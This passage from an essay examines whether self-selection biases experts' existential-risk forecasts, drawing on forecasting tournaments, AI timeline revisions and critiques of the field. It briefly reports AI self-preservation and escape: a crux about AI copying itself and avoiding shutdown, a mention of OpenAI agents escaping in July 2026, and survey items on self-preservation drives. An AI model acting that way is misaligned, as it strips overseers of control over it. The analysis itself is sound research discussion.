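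Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and fear being called alarmist. As a result, they may leave out or play down the more dramatic possibilities. The record supports this only for some quantities. In the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises the research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by about 8 centimetres over the next thirty years. It rose by about 9, and the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. But in 1990 the IPCC had projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the planet has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the projection had assumed.

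### When a warning prevents the event

The increase was slower partly because governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer and also warm the planet. The 1990 projection assumed no such measures, so the lower warming does not count against it. Warnings about Ebola may likewise have helped bring the doctors and money that kept deaths below the forecasts. When people act on a warning, an accurate forecast of what would have happened otherwise can look like a false alarm.

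Suppose specialists correctly say that a hazard has a 30% chance of occurring in the next decade if nobody acts. Governments respond and reduce the risk to 10%, so the chance that nothing happens is 90%. If the specialists had been wrong and the risk had been 3% all along, that chance would have been 97%. A quiet decade is almost equally likely in both cases, so we learn very little from one about whether the specialists were right.

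Allison defends his own failed forecast partly on these grounds. In a 2004 book he wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack in the following decade was more likely than not "on the current path", meaning without much more effort to prevent it. Governments then made that effort, removing all weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries, shutting down or converting more than fifty research reactors, and killing or capturing most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

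But Allison had also bet colleagues $51 against $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, with no exception for successful prevention. Anyone who bets on an event should allow for what governments might do to prevent it. The same applies to Lugar's panel, since he asked for the probability of an attack, not its probability if policy stayed the same.

Allison's other defence is that one decade without an attack proves almost nothing, since a coin with a 51% chance of heads often lands tails. He thought it would take a lifetime of such decades to refute him statistically. In 2018 he again put the chance at 51% or more, for the decade ending in 2024, and again no attack came. The probability of no attack in either decade is at most 24% if he was right, and 90% if the true risk was 5% per decade. The two decades therefore favour the lower figure by nearly 4 to 1, which is far from proof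 but stronger evidence than he allowed. Prevention is also a weaker defence of the second forecast, because he already knew about the measures taken before 2018 when he made it. He admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy" on a subject he felt strongly about.

Researchers can look for traces of a danger, such as arrests, thefts of material and failed attempts, to find out whether it was prevented or never existed. In 2002 American officials told reporters that as many as 5,000 people in the United States had connections to al-Qaeda, according to a news report in Mueller's collection. By July 2007 the intelligence agencies reported that since September 11 they had found only a handful of people in the country with ties to al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the earlier one included mere supporters. But killing al-Qaeda's leaders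 in Afghanistan and Pakistan would not have removed thousands of trained members from American cities, and arrests on that scale would have left a public record. Allison notes that malls, cinemas and stadiums remained easy targets throughout these years. The government could not have guarded them all, so the absence of large attacks on them suggests that officials had overestimated the number of capable terrorists already in the country.

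## Tournaments between specialists and outside forecasters

Lugar questioned only specialists, so we cannot tell whether outsiders would have made smaller errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about threats to humanity. One of the institute's researchers was the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments first identified superforecasters.

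The organisers knew that the format was poorly suited to the subject. Shortly before the event, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are a poor way to forecast existential risks because the stakes are extreme, forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right, and short-term signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

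### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's written arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

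The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years. On questions about distant dates, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. They also gave bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

The institute recruited experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising online. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. At least 23 of the 89 experts counted as AI experts. Some of them may not have worked on AI's dangers, since the category included people who develop AI systems.

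These experts had selected themselves at least twice, by choosing their field and by volunteering for months of work on existential risks, whereas joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster. According to comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

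### The estimates

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (a tenth of humanity dies within five years), any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

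For each hazard, the table gives the answers of experts in that hazard. The gap between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI in percentage points. But nuclear experts' odds of extinction from nuclear war were higher than the superforecasters' by almost the same factor as AI experts' odds of extinction from AI. Nuclear specialists have different journals, funders and colleagues from AI specialists, so exaggeration peculiar to the AI field cannot fully explain the gap.

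Specialists and outside forecasters agreed most about the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. Crises, known arsenals and one past use of the weapons provide evidence on that question, but there is very little evidence on whether such a war would kill everybody. This fits the basic model described earlier. With the same figures for entry and spread, selection alone would need a correlation of 0.6 between belief and entry to produce the gap on AI extinction, but only 0.2 to produce the gap on nuclear catastrophe. The same correlation would produce both gaps if beliefs about AI extinction were nearly three times as spread out as beliefs about nuclear catastrophe. The pattern does not rule out a real difference in knowledge between the groups, which would also matter most on questions with little evidence.

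All the extinction figures may be badly wrong in absolute terms. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The institute's research director said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities, and that both groups might be wrong.

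### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side did much to change the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because no result would embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

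Neither observation is decisive. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in twenty years should give extreme forecasts for the long run and ordinary ones for next year. Someone whose friends and colleagues are mostly worried can be expected to overestimate other people's worry, however they came to their own view. The lack of movement doesn't show that anybody reasoned badly either, since sharing evidence need not bring people's estimates together. It is harder to excuse how little participants learned from the disagreement itself. If eighty people with good forecasting records think a risk is eight times smaller than you do, their estimates are some evidence about the risk.

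Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue in comment threads, in teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### Pairing concerned and sceptical forecasters

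The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer participants and more discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Recruitment for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

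Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view.

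At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and the gap in log-odds had narrowed by about 8%. Some of this movement had little to do with the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously.

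This project is the closest so far to the test proposed at the beginning, in which outsiders study the same material as people who chose the field. The sceptics' estimates barely changed after eighty hours of study. If specialists gave higher estimates simply because they knew arguments that outsiders had not heard, the sceptics' estimates should have risen much more. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics from people whose estimates had stayed below 1% through months of argument the year before. This excluded superforecasters whom the arguments had persuaded, so the project tested the material on the people least likely to accept it.

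Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change participants' estimates. The best one for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates, measured in percentage points. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn little. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, described earlier, resembles this behaviour, although the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

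Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would become more or less worried over time. The researchers thought participants mostly expected their peers to change their minds for good reasons. That may be so, but it also means each side planned to be guided by people who already agreed with it.

The two groups disagreed much less about longer periods. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or make human life very unhappy within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after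 humans arrived.

The sceptics were also concerned about the present century. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is a journal version of the study.

### Nuclear war and the expert panel on AI

In 2024 the institute reported on a similar comparison for nuclear war, with 110 specialists and 41 experienced forecasters. The median specialist put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median forecaster put it at 1%. The study did not focus on AI, so it is further evidence that the gap between specialists and outside forecasters is not limited to AI.

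The institute's panel of AI experts also includes superforecasters for comparison. Its first results, from late 2025, showed few differences between the two groups, though where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy gave broadly similar answers. These questions were mainly about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Specialists and outside forecasters seem to disagree much more about disaster than about technology.

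### Scores on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

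Individual specialists and outside forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and expertise adds little on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

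Both groups were wrong in the same direction on AI, and the superforecasters were more wrong. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models on competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
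| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than four. The experts' forecasts were also poor. If the outcomes are treated as yes-or-no questions and scored on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the experts' average forecasts score about 1.2 and the superforecasters' about 1.6, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5.

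In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts made the larger error. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Self-selection of optimists into technical fields could explain both results.

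The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views about long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Even with scores for all 169 people, a study of this size would often miss a correlation below 0.2, and luck on 38 questions could hide a stronger one. But the result does mean that neither side can use the scores so far to claim that good forecasters agree with it.

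### From capability to catastrophe

Since the experts did better on AI progress, it is tempting to trust them more on AI extinction as well. The trouble is that a forecast of catastrophe has at least two parts. If we ignore disasters caused by weaker systems, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{powerful AI})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{powerful AI})$$

Progress on mathematics tests is evidence about the first factor, the chance that highly capable AI arrives, and the two sides in the concerned-sceptic project already agreed about that. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. A sceptic who held the group's median estimates and became certain that such AI was coming would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.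 Almost all of the disagreement is about the second factor, the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, which depends on what goals AI systems will have, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well governments and companies respond.

Timing matters more, because AI that arrives early leaves more years for something to go wrong before 2100 and fewer years to prepare. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but if the answers are comparable, agreeing on the date would close only about a sixth of the gap between the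 groups in log-odds. The superforecasters should become more worried as AI advances faster than they expected, but their answers suggest they would still be much less worried than the experts.

Anyone who expected rapid progress would have scored well on these questions, even an enthusiast who expected no danger at all.

The specialists have a reasonable reply. Many of the sceptics doubted a catastrophe because they thought the world changes slowly, and they have now underestimated the speed of change in the field at issue. That should make them less confident in the assumption wherever they used it, including in the second factor. How much this matters depends on how heavily each sceptic relied on the assumption. The result of a mathematics contest should barely change the forecast of someone who doubted a catastrophe mainly because it is difficult to kill people in remote places.

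### A record of AI timeline forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress by people who worry about it are easier to check than their forecasts of catastrophe. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose staff include Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project has since publicly graded and revised its forecasts several times.

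In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead objected to press reports about their revised dates and said they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) then found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about three. The scenario was too fast, as one might expect if alarm biased its authors.

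Later revisions instead moved the dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and conceded that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". The method relied on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would.

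The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. This estimate put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had judged too fast in February.

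Every author now thinks that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

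These forecasters moved their dates in both directions, and in August their models gave too little weight to the acceleration that METR went on to report, so they do not seem to lean always towards alarm. Still, they graded themselves, and the November revision rests heavily on one estimate about one company. If METR's lowest plausible figure is right, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold and much less surprising. Several of their methods pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but most extrapolated the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. The forecasters also work together, and Kokotajlo was among the people named most often in the 2022 survey about deference, so others who now move their dates earlier may only be following this group.

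Lifland and colleagues argue separately that companies are not on track to make such a system safe. The accuracy of their predicted dates will not show whether that claim is true.

### Are superforecasters a neutral comparison?

Superforecasters have some advantages as a comparison group. They did not choose a career because they feared a particular hazard, their jobs do not depend on it, and they earned their reputation on questions with checkable answers. Forecasting an AI catastrophe also partly involves forecasting wars, governments and institutions, the subjects superforecasters have practised most.

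The evidence that top forecasters outperform specialists is weaker than their reputation suggests. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* concludes that it is unclear whether good general forecasters beat experts in the experts' own field, though its authors believe that some people forecast much better than others. The two groups tied in the 2022 tournament.

The contests in which superforecasters earned their title may also have selected for low estimates of rare events. Their questions mostly cover short periods, in which few dramatic events happen. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions about upheavals that each have a 3% chance of occurring, and one always answers 1% while the other always answers 5%. In the long run their Brier scores would be equal,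 but there is a 74% chance that none of the ten upheavals occurs and the forecaster who said 1% wins. A contest that promotes its winners would therefore promote the person who underestimates upheavals about three times as often as the person who overestimates them.

Answering hundreds of questions would remove most of this advantage, and superforecasters have usually answered many. But even a long record contains few events of the kind that matter here. It can show that someone is right to expect few coups in a given year, but not whether they can tell a 0.4% chance of extinction from a 3% one.

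The label "superforecaster" covers only some of the people with good forecasting records. Samotsvety, a small team of highly successful forecasters, has given much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. Commenters on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but warned that the two groups had answered different questions. Several members of the concerned group in the 2023 project also had strong forecasting records. Good forecasters who become worried enough to work on AI leave the comparison group, which lowers that group's average risk estimate.

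AI systems, which have no careers, may soon provide another comparison group. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Their developers train them on text that includes the specialists' arguments and the sceptics' replies, so they are not independent of either side. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy, or that of human superforecasters, declines on other kinds of questions.

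## Which threats a self-selected field studies

Forecasters in a tournament estimate the threats that its organisers list. Specialists make a similar list when they decide what to study, and that list can be wrong even if their estimate of the total risk is right. Suppose they correctly put the chance of a global catastrophe at 10%, but attribute nine of those ten percentage points to a threat that accounts for only three. They would then spend most of their effort on less than a third of the danger.

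Founders can cause this error without exaggerating the total risk. They begin with a threat model, an account of who or what would cause the harm and by what steps. People who find it convincing join them, while people who worry more about other threats go elsewhere. The recruits then write the research agendas, review the papers and train their successors.

How long the founders' choice of threat lasts may depend more on training than on hiring. Suppose all the founders study threat A, outsiders find threats A and B equally convincing, and recruiters are twice as likely to take a candidate who shares their view. Two-thirds of the first cohort will study A. If each cohort recruits the next in the same way, the share falls to 56% in the second cohort and 52% in the third, so the founders' influence has almost disappeared. But if training leads four in five recruits to take up their recruiter's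 threat, whatever they thought before, 83% of the third cohort will still study A. If people who favour B stop applying because the field is known for A, the imbalance may not fade at all.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk rests on the values and methods of an unrepresentative group. They were insiders, working at research institutes in the field at Oxford and Cambridge. They call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable for humans to develop into something beyond human. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the total well-being of everyone who might ever live. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

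These beliefs affect the list of threats through the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the field's most cited papers, defined it to include permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as well as extinction. By his definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

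Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's methods applies whatever one thinks of its ethics. Researchers often ask whether a hazard could kill everyone directly. Data limit the plausible scenarios for climate change, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no data to rule out the ways it might kill people. They think this question leads researchers to rank speculative threats above documented ones. Garfinkel noticed the same ranking but thought it could be rational, since research has had less chance to reassure anyone about the speculative threats.

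Cremer and Kemp would rather assess risk as climate scientists do, by also asking who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and what harm responses to it might do. This would change which threats the field studies. It studies supervolcanoes, for example, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it disabled infrastructure that many countries depend on. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet looks fairly safe in isolation, but if a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly.

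Assumptions about technology also affect which remedies get attention. Cremer and Kemp complain that influential authors recommend research into safe AI rather than a halt to AI development because they see technological progress as nearly unstoppable. Their counterexample is a 1976 treaty against weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research into the technology. The complaint applies less well now than it did in 2021, because campaigners for a pause in AI development have become a recognised group within AI safety.

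The two authors propose four changes:

1. Study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible futures.
2. State the moral and factual assumptions behind each risk analysis.
3. Adopt newer methods from climate science and disaster research.
4. Recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and submit policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies and the wider public.

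They expect the fourth change to improve accuracy as well as fairness, and cite work by Hong and Page in which diverse groups outperformed more uniform groups whose members were individually better problem-solvers. The earlier formula for correlated errors shows when this can happen. If ten similar specialists have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, their average has a typical error of 0.8. Ten more varied people whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.1 do better, at 0.65. But if the standard deviation of their errors is 2, their average is worse than the specialists', at 0.87. Diversity therefore improves the estimate only if the newcomers know enough about the subject.

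### The replies

Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that the paper had an unhappy reception among effective altruists and that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied that they would not penalise the authors, and some offered to pay for more criticism. These promises are useful, but a researcher who expects to lose funding may keep quiet even if no funder would withdraw it.

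Other readers disliked the paper itself. One commenter thought it attacked too many ideas at once and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. The commenter said the authors ignored the standard arguments for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and did not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic decision. The authors also doubted that a future without industry would be so bad, and the commenter objected that nearly half of all children would die in such a world. Someone can therefore count the permanent loss of industry as a disaster without being a transhumanist.

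It is also unclear how many researchers hold the views that Cremer and Kemp attribute to the field. They drew their evidence mainly from the field's best-known books and papers and did not survey its members. One researcher replied that in five or six years of work on existential risk, neither strong longtermism nor transhumanism had ever had much appeal.

Two years later, 18 researchers called for a wider range of methods, disciplines and moral views in their *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). They said the power to support research should be spread across the community instead of held by a few funders. They conceded that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

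John Halstead, a researcher who has written on climate risk, objected that those calling for more diversity gave no criteria for how much they wanted, or of what kind. He pointed out that they did not want more homophobes or more supporters of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and suspected that by "diversity" they meant more left-wing politics. Futerman rejected this account of their motives and thought a broader community could negotiate its own limits. Another commenter observed that the most activist dissenters tend to crowd out quieter ones. A field that becomes more open may therefore select for confidence and end up with a second dominant view instead of many views.

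### The case for a narrow focus on extinction

Almost everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, whatever they believe about the distant future. The post *Existential risk is badly named* therefore argues for separating extinction from technological stagnation, because the case against extinction is stronger and depends on fewer disputed values. Cremer and Kemp want a similar separation. A commenter on *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, who is "not really a longtermist", still thinks recruiting people to work on AI and biological threats is more important, for the sake of people alive now or soon.

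Halstead's reply to the pluralists gives another argument for specialisation. He estimates that effective altruism makes up less than 1% of the social movements trying to do good, and that nearly all the rest already work on subjects such as climate change, education and homelessness. If he is right, a small group with unusual priorities adds to the variety of threats people study worldwide, even if its own members think alike.

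For someone who counts only people alive today, the case for concentrating on extinction depends on whose estimates they believe. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' medians were 6% for extinction and 20% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Taken at face value, these figures imply expected deaths equal to 6% of humanity from extinction and at least 1.4% from lesser catastrophes (a tenth of the remaining 14 percentage points), which is a good reason to concentrate on extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 9%, which imply 1% from extinction and at least 0.8% from lesser catastrophes, so a reader who trusts them has little reason to neglect disasters that most people would survive.

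The wider literature covers many hazards. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,437 documents and found ten clusters of research that correspond to major risks. These clusters divide the field by hazard, an approach that Cremer and Kemp, one of the paper's co-authors, had criticised.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers have measured the separation most thoroughly between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers work mainly on loss of control, misuse and technical failure, while ethics researchers work mainly on harms that already occur, such as biased decisions and surveillance.

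Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety. They had a language model grade how seriously each paper dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these grades, 95.4% of the papers did neither to any real extent, and only 59 did both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. The grades are rough, since the researchers' own first scores agreed only moderately with the model's, and they revised some of their scores after reading the model's reasons.

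The two groups' lists of threats differ accordingly. Only ethics papers used words for racial disparity or for people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only safety papers used words for catastrophic risk or for hidden "backdoors" in models. But both groups worried about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

Disengagement from a neighbouring field is normal in science, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not compare their 95.4% with the figure for any other pair of specialities. They also collected the ethics papers from two ethics conferences and many of the safety papers from safety laboratories, where one would expect the least contact between the fields. They do not recommend merging the groups, partly because separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry. If ethics and safety researchers both identify weak governance as a danger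 without reading each other's work, their agreement is better evidence than agreement within either group.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) avoids some of this problem because most of the papers it analyzed came from general AI and language conferences. It examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If authors who work in only one of the fields had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. Still, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the fields are less distinct than they appear from co-authorship alone.

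They also conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole co-author network, rather than from the divide between the camps.

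### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

People's ideas of what AI is also affect which threats they take seriously. In the survey described earlier, Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Someone who sees AI as a tool will look for harm from the people who own it. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

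| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce such AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

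Safety researchers and academics disagree much more about whether people can switch AI off and how soon it will arrive than about whether it will have goals and drives. Safety researchers' choice of threat may therefore depend more on doubts about human control than on a special view of what AI is. But the evidence is thin, because only seven safety researchers seem to have answered (all their averages are multiples of one-seventh).

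The two clusters describe beliefs that tend to go together, but many people hold some of each. Of all respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field assigns these two views to opposite clusters, but at least 20% of respondents must have held both.

### Can a field's priorities change?

Many people were first drawn to AI safety by the threat of takeover by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, mostly people already worried about such risks, to rate whether each threat should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average rating was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, which 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on, and −0.14 for misaligned takeover. When respondents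 were asked to name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

The negative figure is weak evidence that attendees had turned away from the older threat. If answers varied by about one point, the margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so −0.14 could easily be chance. The figure also combines the answers of two groups that disagreed. People who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

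The question asked about changes to current spending, so the answers did not show which threat people feared most. A respondent might think misaligned AI is twice as dangerous as a human power grab, believe it already gets nine times the money, and sensibly vote to shift some of that money to power grabs. One attendee wrote that all the threats deserved more support and that their answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A commenter noted that some people may have voted to increase spending on everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something.

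The +0.78 is harder to explain away and suggests some openness. A person can seize power with AI only if the AI largely obeys, so attendees were giving more weight to a danger that arises when AI is a controllable tool. People committed to their founders' scenario would have had little reason to do this. Respondents also gave different reasons in the published comments. One thought politicians and the public would understand the threat more easily, and another expected it to come from the national security agencies that might otherwise be trusted to handle AI risks.

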